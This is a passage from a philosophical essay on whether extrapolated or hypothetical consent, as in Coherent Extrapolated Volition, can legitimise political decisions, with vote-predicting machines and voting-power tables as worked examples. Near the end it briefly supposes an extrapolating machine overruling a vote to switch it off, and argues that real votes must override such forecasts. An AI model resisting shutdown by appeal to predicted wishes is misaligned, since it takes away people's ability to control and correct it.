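3. "Because", in this sense, is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. Therefore, the underlying reasons justify the action or institution.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

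The two problems form a dilemma. If consent matters because it engages a person's will, hypothetical consent fails, since it shows only that the will would have been engaged. If consent matters because it shows that the person has good reasons, those reasons can justify the decision on their own. Suppose Z's counterparts oppose the measure because it would poison a river. The danger to the river is the argument against the measure, and a tally of counterparts is at most evidence that the argument is good. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can be evidence of this sort, but its defenders usually want more from it.

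He accepts the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument but rejects the fifth, using a comparison with chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to explain something that happens whenever a substance dissolves, solubility may be the best explanation, even though some physical structure underlies it in every case. Hypothetical consent could work in the same way. The patient might agree to the transfusion out of fear, out of love of life or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all of these cases, and only because she would agree, then her hypothetical consent justifies the transfusion, rather than any particular reason behind it.

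This reply depends on the conditions under which the person is imagined to agree. An observer can ask what someone would agree to if he were awake, or if he knew that a bridge was unsafe, without needing to care why he would agree. But an observer who asks what he would agree to if he were rational may already be asking what there is good reason to do, and then those reasons, rather than his hypothetical consent, would justify the decision. Knowing more, the first of Yudkowsky's four improvements, is therefore easier to defend on Enoch's terms than any improvement that requires judging what good thinking would conclude.

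### Blood and salt

Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent only if it serves the purpose that makes actual consent important. He looks for that purpose in autonomy and compares five patients who will each die without a transfusion. Some are afraid of needles, and others are Christian Scientists, whose religion, in his example, forbids the treatment.

| Patient | Answer, real or hypothetical | Has the patient made a decision? | Would treatment violate a deep commitment? |
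|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, with no objection | Yes | No | No |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | No | Yes | No |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes | Yes |

Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the first two. He is unsure about the others, but sure that treating a Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating someone who is afraid of needles. Since both would refuse, perhaps equally firmly, the difference must lie in how they relate to their own desires. The anxious patient may want to be rid of his fear, but the Christian Scientist stands by her objection and wants it to guide her actions, so treating her is "an assault on her very self".

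Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means being treated in line with one's deep commitments. Non-alienation answers the Transitivity Argument because the content of the commitment does not matter. The doctor need not think that Christian Science gives anyone a good reason to refuse blood, and a Jehovah's Witness's refusal would count in the same way. Non-alienation also explains the appeal of Yudkowsky's third improvement. Fred wants to kill Steve because of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, much as the patient hopes to outgrow his fear of needles.

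A person's commitments can also conflict with his hypothetical answers. Enoch imagines an unconscious man who sincerely believes in Christian Science but who, if he woke up, would give in to his fear of death and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch does not know what the doctors should do, and suspects that both the commitment and the hypothetical request carry some weight. He thinks that if the man were awake and asked for blood, the doctors should clearly give it to him. But an idealised version of the man, with more self-control and no other changes, would refuse it. Making someone more like the person he wishes to be can therefore mean holding him to a principle he would abandon when it mattered.

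Enoch calls the other part of autonomy *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over a matter that is one's own to decide. In his example, his daughter will not pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she wrongs him because the decision is his.

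Hypothetical consent can satisfy non-alienation, because it can reveal what someone is committed to, but it cannot satisfy sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. He finds the same contrast in sex, where people care most about having the final say and hypothetical consent cannot override a refusal.

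Enoch thinks that in politics people care about both values, but especially about sovereignty, because they want to know who gets to decide. If two people disagree over a policy and one coerces the other, he finds it ludicrous for the coercer to say that the other person's liberty is intact because the policy suits their deeper commitments. He concedes that suiting everyone's commitments counts in an arrangement's favour, but says a dictatorship that did this while giving the governed no say would be "still very much a dictatorship". He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

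That conclusion rests on the claim that political autonomy is mainly about sovereignty, which Enoch presents as a strong intuition without arguing for it at length. The comparison with salt is inexact, because no citizen has the final say over a law. In a democracy, sovereignty can only mean a share in a decision that the citizens make together, and Enoch's dictatorship fails even this weaker standard. A defender of an extrapolated count could answer that, unlike in a dictatorship, the people's attitudes determine the result. But a dictator could also study his subjects carefully and do whatever suited them, without their deciding anything.

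### Justified without being binding

Stark defends hypothetical consent while agreeing with its critics that it cannot bind people. She thinks that theorists such as Rawls never needed it to, because they use it to show that certain political principles are justified, not that citizens have a duty to obey them. Rawls explains that duty separately, by arguing that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to them.

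Stark distinguishes legitimacy from obligation by pointing out that an American can recognise the Canadian government as legitimate without having to obey it. She also rejects the charge that hypothetical agreement is only a vivid way of presenting principles already known to be just. On her reading of Rawls, the fact that people in a fair position would choose the principles makes them just. Citizens who disagree about religion and morality need a basis for common rules that does not assume one side is right, and what suitably idealised people would choose can provide it.

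This is a good defence, and it shows that an extrapolated population's verdict could contribute to an argument. But Stark uses "legitimate" to mean "justified", which is different from having the right to enforce a decision. On her account, the state may coerce people only if they already have a duty to obey, and hypothetical consent does not give them that duty. She also does not think it makes obedience voluntary, since a patient who has an operation against her will has not had it voluntarily, even if she had every reason to have it. Her position is close to that of Simmons, who thought hypothetical agreement could defend an institution but not give it authority. An extrapolated vote against the measure could show that it is a bad law, but Stark's argument would not entitle anyone to strike it down on that basis.

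### Refusals that do not count

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) tries to show that consent nobody gave can create an obligation. He starts from the view that only consent can put one adult under another's authority. On this view, consent has no force if the person gave it under duress or was seriously misled, but refusal always has force, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund proposes that refusal can also be void.

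In an example of Estlund's, a flight attendant tells Joe after a plane crash to follow her instructions so that she can help the injured, and Joe refuses. If she could have authority over him only with his consent, he would have escaped it by behaving badly. Estlund thinks this is absurd. Because it was wrong of Joe to refuse, his refusal is void, and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*. Her authority is more than good advice, because Joe should obey her even when she makes small mistakes. If she sends him to fetch bandages when it would be wiser to secure drinking water first, he should still fetch the bandages.

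Most citizens have never had a chance to refuse their government's authority. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) argues that the chance would have made no difference to those for whom refusal would be wrong, because their refusal would have been void. He argues that refusing a reasonably competent democracy would be wrong because, if everyone promised to obey, fewer people would break the law whenever they thought it mistaken, and governments could afford projects that they now cannot. He cites an official estimate that the United States lost $353 billion to tax evasion in 2001. He admits that he is partly guessing, since nobody knows how many tax evaders would pay if they believed that the law bound them.

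In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank (2016) argues that the theory faces a dilemma. If a person already has a duty to do something, they do not need to consent to it. The duty not to kill for pleasure, for example, applies to people who never agreed to it. If the duty to consent instead comes from a broader duty, people can usually choose how to fulfil that broader duty. A man who has promised to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month must lend something, but it need not be the hedge trimmer on Saturday. Similarly, citizens with a general duty to help society make good decisions could refuse the authority of an extrapolated count and instead study the issues before voting, or campaign for a second vote.

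Others doubt that there is any authority left to explain. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, imagines a group in grave danger whose self-appointed leader tells everyone to do the right things. The members ought to do those things, but explaining this may not require the claim that she has also acquired authority over them. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that no theory in this family, including normative consent, shares enough of the virtues of real consent to establish a duty to obey the state.

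Enoch also thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because Estlund asks what a person would do if she acted rightly, and the reasons that make consent right seem able to create the authority directly. Estlund replies that an explanation can still hold when there is a more basic one. Facts about the crash may explain why Joe ought to consent, and his duty to consent may still help explain why he must obey. This seems logically correct, but it does not establish that his duty to consent actually helps explain why he must obey.

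Estlund's hardest problem is to say which refusals are void. It can be wrong to refuse to lend a friend a car, especially if she has often lent hers, but she still may not take it. Refusing sex can also be wrong, for instance when it is done only to hurt a partner, but the refusal is still completely binding. Estlund tentatively suggests that these cases differ from authority because consent to sex or borrowing permits someone to do something to a person or their property, whereas consent to authority only puts a person under a duty. Yet it is odd that people can wrongly refuse a gentle touch and thereby block it, but cannot block a duty to hand over much of their income in the same way. Estlund calls this "an important unanswered question", and it needs more work before anyone should accept his theory.

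If normative consent could authorise decisions, it might favour extrapolation over voting. In a dissertation on Estlund's theory, Hall argues that normative consent would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the moral problem at hand, and that procedures designed to find correct answers would do this better than democratic ones. An accurate extrapolation would be a strong candidate for such a procedure.

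However, normative consent would create only a duty to obey. Estlund stresses that it gives nobody permission to do anything to anyone. This makes it a poor fit for CEV, which needs permission more than obedience. Under Estlund's distinction between duties and impositions, a machine that altered people's bodies to stop them ageing would be imposing on them, like someone who borrows a car without the owner's consent.

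### Silence and refusal

The case for extrapolation is strongest when nobody can ask the people concerned. An unconscious patient has made no decision for the doctor to override, so the main remaining question is which treatment would suit her commitments, and an accurate extrapolation answers it. But its usefulness depends on the person having commitments. A man with advanced Alzheimer's disease has formed them over a lifetime, but a newborn has none, so whoever extrapolates her must first decide how she would grow up, and the wishes of her extrapolated self depend heavily on that decision. The patient's case is also simpler than politics because her treatment is for her alone. When officials guess what absent people would want and impose the result on everyone, they need a justification that also satisfies the people who are present.

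A prediction's accuracy matters less when people could answer but nobody has asked them. The gardener may have known exactly what the owner would have paid. Enoch mentions a similar case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone borrowing it without asking, because the colleague also cares about being asked. A faithful extrapolation of an electorate might likewise show that its members wanted to vote on the matter themselves, and anyone who then enforced the extrapolated result would be ignoring part of what the extrapolation showed.

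Hypothetical consent may be enough for small matters. Enoch's colleague Tom Dougherty suggested the example of gently waking a stranger on a train at the last stop, which hardly anyone would mind. Public officials make many decisions of about this importance, and could reasonably base them on what people would probably say. The case for asking people grows stronger as the stakes rise, and an extrapolator who is confident of the answer has little to lose by asking.

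An extrapolated vote has the least authority over people who have been asked and have said no, though even their refusal is not always final. Enoch adapts a case from John Stuart Mill in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and an onlooker who does not speak his language holds him back. The man objects, but he would not want to cross if he knew the bridge was unsafe. Holding him may be permissible until an interpreter arrives. If he still wants to cross after he understands the danger, the onlooker can no longer appeal to what he would want if he knew.

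Z's members are in the position of the man at the bridge, and an emergency might justify delaying the measure until someone could explain their mistake. If they hear the facts and vote for it again, the prediction that information would change their minds was wrong. The extrapolator can then defend the extrapolated result only by adding improvements, such as better values or more years of argument, and each of these gives Z's members more reason to say that the counterpart is someone else. Enoch makes a similar point about a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake. An editor who corrects it in her absence may be respecting her wishes. If she is present and insists that it is not a mistake, the editor may still think the change serves her deeper artistic aims, but cannot claim to be respecting her right to decide.

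A defender could try to combine Stark with Estlund. The extrapolated population's agreement would show that the decision was justified, and the real population's refusal would be void, so people would have a duty to comply. But Estlund voids a refusal only when it is morally wrong, and Z's members have made an honest mistake about a fact, while X's members have made no factual mistake. The defender would have to show that it was morally wrong, not merely unwise, for them to reject the extrapolated count. Some refusals might meet that standard, such as a majority's vote to let a minority starve. Estlund's argument would then give the majority a duty to obey the extrapolated decision, but permission to impose it on them would have to come from the minority's right not to starve, which does not depend on what anyone's counterpart would say.

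## What casting a vote adds to having one's view predicted

Better forecasts would answer many complaints about extrapolated votes. To see which would remain, suppose that a machine always correctly predicts how each citizen would vote, without improving anyone's judgment. On election day nobody votes, and the machine announces the result that the election would have had. Bloc Z's mistake stays in the count, and the measure passes by 65 to 35. The outcome is the same as if the citizens had voted, so anything they have lost must be something else.

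### Three voters and a predictor

Ann, Ben and Cal decide a proposal by majority vote, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The result matches Ann's vote three quarters of the time, because it differs only when Ben and Cal both vote the other way. Her vote decides the result only when Ben and Cal disagree with each other, which happens half the time.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, calls a voter successful if she gets the result she voted for, and decisive if her vote was also crucial to it. Under any voting rule and any odds, her chance of success equals her chance of being decisive plus what Barry, an earlier theorist, called luck, the chance of getting her way without being crucial. Ann's 3/4 chance of success is made up of 1/2 decisiveness and 1/4 luck. If every combination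 of votes is equally likely, twice a voter's success equals one plus her decisiveness, and some theorists concluded that the two were one quantity on different scales. The paper proves that the equation holds for every voting rule only when all combinations are equally likely.

Perfect prediction pulls the two quantities apart even at even odds:

| Procedure | Ann gets the result she prefers | The opposite opinion would have changed the result | A different act would have changed the result |
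|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Perfect prediction | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Ann keeps her 3/4, but she has no ballot left to change.

This loss may seem trivial in a large electorate. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) assumes that everyone else votes at random and derives that a voter's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Among a million voters, the chance of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250, and the chance of getting one's way is about 50.04 per cent.

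Decisiveness is a poor measure of what a voter does, however. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, consider a vote of three to nil. No voter was decisive, since the proposal would have passed even if any one of them had opposed it, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to pass it. To measure each voter's part, they imagine one of the three changing sides. A given voter would be decisive in two of the three ways this could happen, so they credit her with an efficacy of 2/3. Averaged over all eight ways in which three people can vote, Ann's efficacy is also 2/3, which is more than her decisiveness and less than her success. Someone who votes with a large majority therefore exercises a power that a citizen whose vote the machine predicts does not, even if that citizen's opinion helped cause the result.

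### Equality that people can see

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that voting matters because people disagree about justice. He holds that a political society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. They cannot confirm this by inspecting the laws, because each will judge the laws by a different idea of equality, but they can all see that everyone has one vote.

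A machine that gave every predicted vote the same weight would treat people as equals, but they would have to take its operators' word for it. The operators could fix this by publishing the program, showing each citizen her own predicted vote, and asking a thousand randomly chosen people to cast real ballots for comparison. If the predictions matched the ballots every time, Christiano's principle would be a much weaker objection to the machine. No one could check extrapolated votes against real ballots, because no real person has the counterpart's improvements.

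Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that flipping a coin and drawing lots also uphold equality, so equality cannot be all that voting provides.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that voting respects people's judgement. In a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), he calls majority decision a "respectful procedure" and not merely a technical device for getting people to act together. A person who counts an opponent's vote takes their opinion seriously without having to agree with it. Eisgruber thinks Waldron is wrong to infer from the mere fact of disagreement both that governments must be neutral and that majority voting is desirable because it is neutral in the right way. If Eisgruber is right, disagreement alone does not show that a vote is necessary.

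In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that there is no reason to expect courts that strike down legislation to protect rights better than democratic legislatures do, and that judicial review is democratically illegitimate whatever its results. The perfect predictor is not much like a court, because it never replaces a citizen's opinion with a better one. An extrapolator does this to the members of Z, so Waldron's second argument applies to it almost fully.

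### Influence and control

In *Rule Over None II*, Niko Kolodny (2014) distinguishes correspondence, in which a decision matches a person's judgement, from influence, in which her judgement helps to bring the decision about. He values equal influence because it keeps people from being one another's superiors, and his defence of democracy does not claim "that it gives people what they want". Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Kolodny's description of having no superiors as "having no other individual as master". The predictor gives Ann the same correspondence as an election would, but no opportunity to influence the result.

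It is less clear that this makes anyone her superior. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an "algocrat", an artificial intelligence that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Unlike a king or a plutocrat, it does not live among its subjects or enjoy privileges at their expense, so an argument against social hierarchy may not rule it out. Someone who thinks the argument does rule it out has to reply that the people who build, maintain and can alter such machines would stand above everyone else. Even then, there might be remedies for hierarchy other than elections. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, doubts that Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive, and suggests that egalitarians should be open to such alternatives.

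Philip Pettit's theory applies more directly to machines, because he worries about domination by the state as well as by individuals. In his sense, people are dominated when they live under a power that can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because the master could stop him. Pettit therefore denies, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, that even a benevolent despot is legitimate. He thinks citizens escape domination by the state when they share equally in controlling it, through a system of influence that is open and acceptable to all of them.

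Pettit also gives a test of whether citizens have enough control. Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of someone's house. If the system is working, the owner can regard the decision as tough luck, like a natural accident, and has no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will. The perfect predictor might pass this test on the day of a decision, because nobody chose the result. But Pettit considers a similar case, in which a robot with no will of its own does whatever the citizens wish, and he doubts that any robot could keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. Even if one could, somebody must decide to install it, and people need a way to question whether it should stay.

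An election also lets citizens remove whoever is in charge. Pettit holds that citizens owe a legitimate state restraint more than obedience. If they object to a law, they should contest it within the system, through elections, courts, the media, demonstrations or civil disobedience. If the predictor has replaced every procedure through which they could change a law or dismiss the people who made it, they have few ways left to contest it within the system, and so less reason to confine themselves to those ways.

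### Dependence without intention

A defender of prediction can reply that the result still depends on what Ann is like. If she had held the opposite opinion, the result would have been different half the time, just as with ballots.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö also defines democracy in terms of dependence. Roughly, a collective choice is democratic if the majority's will was enough to cause it and the opposite will would have caused the opposite choice. Arrhenius, in *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, objects that a benevolent dictator could meet both conditions. She does what the majority wants because the majority wants it, and would have done the opposite if the majority had wanted that, but she could change her mind at any time. Arrhenius therefore requires the outcome to follow the majority's expressed will in every possible voting situation, including those in which the dictator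 would prefer to ignore it.

A machine that could not depart from its predictions could not change its mind. But Tännsjö and Arrhenius are both concerned with wishes that people actually express. Tännsjö explicitly excludes what a person would prefer if she were better informed or perfectly rational, as well as her real preferences if she has hidden them. Arrhenius is less strict, but he still requires that voters have a reasonable chance to express what they want. He imagines members of parliament who get drunk at a party before a vote and press the wrong buttons, so that the parliament chooses B although most of them wanted A. He is inclined to call B the democratic decision anyway, because they had their chance. A machine that read their minds would have enacted A without giving them any chance to express what they wanted.

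A decision can depend on facts about a person without being under her control. A patient's blood pressure may determine the dose her doctor prescribes, but she does not choose the dose by having that blood pressure. A decision that depends on people's opinions may give them more control, because they can revise their opinions for reasons. If the machine that predicts their views updates its predictions daily, one citizen can change the result on purpose by persuading another, so a public that argued about politics would keep some control over the machine.

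Ann could no longer use her vote for anything except reporting her opinion. Tännsjö describes a member of a majority who votes for the minority's proposal because defeat would hurt the minority badly, and because she hopes they will return the favour. A good enough machine would predict this concession and count it, but the voter herself would not have made it, so the minority would have no favour to return.

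Extrapolation also takes away people's power to change the result by persuading each other. Ann's counterpart has already considered the relevant facts and arguments, so Ben cannot change its vote by telling Ann about them. A campaign could change the mind of everyone in the country without changing the extrapolated count, unless it also changed the deeper commitments from which the machine starts. The middle column of the table describes this situation poorly, because the result now depends on an opinion that Ann herself does not hold.

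### Judging procedures by their results

Richard Arneson, a leading instrumentalist about democracy, denies that a ballot has this kind of value. In his view, a vote is a small share of power over other people, and nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them produces better results than the alternatives. An instrumentalist has no reason to prefer ballots to a perfect predictor, except perhaps the side effects of voting, and has a strong reason to prefer an extrapolated count if it is wiser. Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist would have to go further and accept a moral obligation to hand power to an AI if it could reliably govern better than people do.

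Instrumentalists can object that real majorities are often poorly informed. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, concedes that much of the electorate does not know who holds important offices or which candidates agree with them. He points out that parents also do badly in surveys about raising healthy and educated children, yet may still raise them well, but this shows only that ignorant voters might choose well. Majorities can also be manipulated. Someone may have planted Z's misconception deliberately, and a real vote counts a planted opinion the same as any other.

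Elections also leave out many of the people they affect. Suppose the hundred voters have 40 children, who will one day have to pay for the measure. If 36 of the children would grow up to oppose it and 4 to support it, adding their predicted votes gives 69 for and 71 against, and the measure fails. People not yet born might shift the result further. Children and future people cannot vote anyway, so the arguments about influence and control don't count against predicting their votes. Without a prediction, usually somebody else guesses at their interests or nobody considers them. This is a good reason to supplement a real vote with predictions, though the adults still lose something if predictions replace it.

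Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to power. He asks the expert "what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), written during an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers justifying the inference with the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. He finds the result implausible, because people could then settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is true. He thinks the principle is no more plausible when applied to economists.

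Estlund's own principle is that expertise justifies power only if people of every reasonable outlook could accept the claim to expertise. He does not require the agreement of the crazy or the vicious. But a reasonable person might suspect that highly educated people share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their education does good. Estlund does not say that this suspicion is correct, only that a reasonable person could hold it, which is enough to defeat the claim to expertise.

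Caplan objects in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer to the question of who should be boss than "because there are more of us". Estlund grants in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and says he always meant the question to have good answers in some cases. Caplan is right that numbers alone are not a good answer. Estlund's own answer, as in his jury comparison, combines reliability with acceptability to all reasonable people. He allows that more accurate procedures may exist, so showing that extrapolation is more accurate would not refute him.

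Extrapolation is harder for Estlund to dismiss than rule by economists, because it ranks each citizen below only her own extrapolated self. Ann does not have to accept that her neighbours are wiser than she is. But defending extrapolation requires a similar inference, from knowing what Ann would decide to being entitled to decide it for her. Estlund's comparison with medicine applies here, since a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill.

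These arguments do not show that people should keep the vote whatever the consequences. Lechterman suspects that many people would give up the sense that their laws were their own work to reduce injustice dramatically. If an extrapolator could end a famine, any voter who could block it would have a powerful reason not to. For a zoning plan or a modest tax cut, the gain would have to be very certain to outweigh the loss of the vote.

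### Outvoted by oneself

In 1962, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim described democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces a choice of its own. In a passage that Futility Closet's *By the People* (2025) reproduces, he asked why someone who disagreed with the machine's choice should feel any obligation to accept it. According to *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993), the difficulty is that the outvoted citizen seems to contradict herself. She voted for A because she thinks A ought to be enacted, but the machine chose B, and because she believes in democracy, she also thinks B ought to be enacted.

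One solution, in *Wollheim's paradox of democracy*, is that a voter who prefers policy A but accepts the majority's choice of B is answering two questions, with different considerations for each. She prefers A on the merits of the policies, but accepts B as what the community should do now that its members have disagreed and voted. People make the same distinction when they go along with friends to a restaurant they voted against.

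Suppose that Ann and Ben vote for a measure and Cal votes against it, so it passes two to one. Ann has a fact wrong, and her extrapolated self would vote against the measure. The extrapolated count is therefore two to one against, and Ann loses because of the vote attributed to her.

The two-question solution does not help Ann much. An ordinary loser gives way to other people, whose opinions count for as much as her own, but Ann is in the majority among the three people who will live under the law. She could defer to her counterpart's better information, but then she would be changing her answer to the first question and could simply vote against the measure herself. If she hears the information and still favours the measure, she has no reason to favour its defeat in answering the second question, unless she owes her counterpart the same respect as she owes Ben and Cal, which is hard to believe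 because her counterpart will never pay a tax or obey a law.

Pettit doubts Rousseau's claim that outvoted citizens were mistaken about their own will, because the claim seems to depend on a dubious doctrine of the "real" will, much like the one Berlin attacked. Ann would have to accept such a doctrine to see herself as in the minority at all.

She might have a better reason to accept the result if she had agreed beforehand to let the extrapolated count decide.

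### Authorisation, veto and repeal

Pettit gives an example of power that does not dominate. A traveller who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips gives her passport to a friend and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she asks for it on a Friday and he refuses, he frustrates her present wish but enforces terms she set. Voters who know they sometimes make mistakes like Z's could similarly authorise a machine to overrule them.

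A vote on whether to use the machine would restore real influence over that one question. If Ann, Ben and Cal decide it by majority, each has the usual 3/4 chance of being on the winning side and 1/2 chance of casting the deciding vote. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* gives a reason to think the vote could also make later decisions legitimate. On this account, people who support their system of government because it fits their convictions about justice license it to rule them. They may dislike particular laws, but they cannot consistently affirm the system and resist its rule. If Ann affirmed extrapolation in this way, she would have a reason to accept her defeat.

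But affirmation makes rule legitimate only over the people who give it. Cal may have voted against using the machine and may never come to support it. Ordinary democracies have this problem too, but in them Cal can work to change each law as it comes up. Affirmation is also an attitude that Ann may lose. Pettit warns that freely choosing to enter a relationship does not prevent domination within it, and cites the Roman slave contract, in which a foreigner might accept slavery in return for a life in Rome. The traveller's arrangement is different because she can always have her passport back in a week. Authorisation that cannot be ended in this way is more like the slave contract than the traveller's arrangement.

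A veto gives voters a say over each decision. The machine proposes a measure, which takes effect only if a majority approves, as with some proposals from real citizens' assemblies. The numbers return to 3/4 and 1/2 every time, but on a narrower question than before. *Success versus decisiveness* calls this kind of voting body a "take-it-or-leave-it" committee, which can only accept or reject what an outside body proposes. If the machine offers compromise S to people who would all prefer A, they can choose only between S and the existing law, and if it offers nothing, they have no vote.

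Giving every individual a veto would be safer for a proposal's opponents but much worse for its supporters. If three voters are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, an opponent always gets her way, while a supporter succeeds only if both of the others agree, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten voters, a supporter's chance falls to 1 in 512. An individual veto protects people from having a new measure imposed on them, but it also lets any one person impose the existing law on everyone else.

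The majority veto has another drawback when voters cannot follow the machine's reasons. They may approve its proposals on trust, which comes close to what Cristina Lafont calls blind deference, or reject good ones out of fear. But when voters understand what they are approving, the veto largely removes the problem of legitimacy, because the decision is theirs. The extrapolated population then only drafts proposals, and its verdict has the authority of advice.

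With a power of repeal, the machine's decisions take effect at once, but real voters can reverse them or switch the machine off. This restores people's ability to contest and reverse decisions and to remove the decision-maker, but only after a delay. If repeal votes take place every four years, a measure that most people reject may stay in force for nearly four years. Repeal also changes the default, because a tied vote leaves a measure in force, whereas it would block a measure that needed a majority's approval.

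The power to repeal a decision is of little use if the decision can't be undone. Voters can restore an old tax rate, but they can't bring back an extinct species or a demolished city. Repeal would also be of little use if the machine could overrule a vote to switch it off based on its forecast of the voters' later opinions, as CEV might. People therefore have to actually cast the votes that control the machine, and those votes have to override its forecasts. Measures that are easy to reverse could then take effect subject to repeal, while irreversible ones waited until voters approved them.

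A single vote may not authorise rule by extrapolation for later generations. An editorial, *The Imperfection of Politics*, recalls an old puzzle about whether a society acts democratically if it votes to abolish its democratic procedures, and notes that this was a real possibility in the 1930s. Even if the first vote was faultless, people born afterwards took no part in it. A defender of extrapolation can reply that the robot, unlike a dictator, would take account of their opinions as they grew up. Its decisions would then suit their views, but they would not have chosen who or what decides. Pettit argues that unless they can reopen that choice, they are subject to the will of the people who installed the robot.

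Existing constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, and most people do not think this makes them illegitimate. But constitutions can usually be amended. A founding generation may likewise leave an extrapolator to its grandchildren if they can dismiss it by a vote no harder to win than the one that adopted it, though the founders have no similar claim to forbid its dismissal.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after about nineteen years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions and other obstacles could prevent people from using it. If the machine's authorisation lapsed every nineteen years, its supporters would have to win a new majority each time to keep it in use.

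Even regular renewal would not be enough if the machine had shaped the voters' opinions. Arrhenius describes a dictator who controls people's minds and then does what the majority wants, and he suggests that a decision is democratic only if voters formed their preferences independently enough. A generation that had grown up under an extrapolator might renew it freely, or only because nobody remembered how to govern without it. For the choice to remain open, the country would have to keep its parliament, parties and electoral rolls working while the machine made the decisions.

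## How the design of the extrapolation settles the result

Voters who authorise an extrapolator also have to decide how it will work, or let somebody else decide. Before the extrapolation starts, the designers need instructions on how to improve people, how to add up what the improved people want, and whose wishes to include. Different instructions can produce opposite results from the same population.

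### One electorate, four results

Correcting the facts turned the hundred voters' 65 to 35 majority for the measure into a 60 to 40 majority against it. Suppose the designers also let each counterpart hear every serious argument about the measure. The members of bloc Y, who opposed it even when they knew the facts, now support it. Then the designers add the last of Yudkowsky's improvements and have the counterparts grow up together, influencing one another over decades of imagined history. By the end, bloc X has turned against the measure.

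| Improvements | X (40) | Z (25) | Y (35) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual vote) | For | For | Against | Passes, 65 to 35 |
| Facts | For | Against | Against | Fails, 40 to 60 |
| Facts and longer argument | For | Against | For | Passes, 75 to 25 |
| Facts, longer argument and growing up together | Against | Against | For | Fails, 35 to 65 |

In the last count, all hundred people are on the opposite side from the one they voted for. Yet each step looks reasonable, because most people would rather decide after hearing the arguments than before, and most people's values do develop around other people. A designer who wants the measure to pass can stop at the third row, one who wants it to fail can stop at the second or go on to the fourth, and either can claim to be following the will of the people.

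Yudkowsky would call this gerrymandering. Arbital also gives a practical reason for restraint. If a team needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed inspection would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

Yudkowsky allows a machine to try other definitions if the first yields no agreement. The search must look only for coherence, cover few possibilities and stop at the first result that is good enough. It must not invent agreement, and a Last Judge has to check the result. He would accept, for example, a rule that varied how far to extrapolate and tried two orders of evaluation.

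Suppose the machine follows such a rule, starting with the facts and adding one improvement at a time until enough counterparts agree. If 60 per cent is enough, it stops after the facts and the measure fails. If the rule requires two thirds, the machine goes on to the longer arguments, finds 75 per cent in favour and passes the measure. If it requires 80 per cent, the machine never gets an answer. Whoever set the threshold has decided the outcome, perhaps without knowing it, even though nobody picked a result to suit themselves.

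The designers have no special right to make such choices, since knowing how the machine works is only another kind of expertise. The electorate has a better claim, and could vote on the idealisation before anyone runs it. In an example from Arbital, two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to programming the other's figure into an AI, but they could agree to program in sound methods of inference and let the AI work out the mass. Arbital notes that this is easier before anyone has seen the answer. The three blocs might likewise agree on a procedure if none of them knew its result. But an electron has a mass whatever method anyone uses, so a method can be judged by whether it gets the mass right. It is much less clear what would make an idealisation of the hundred voters wrong.

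### What a fully informed person would want

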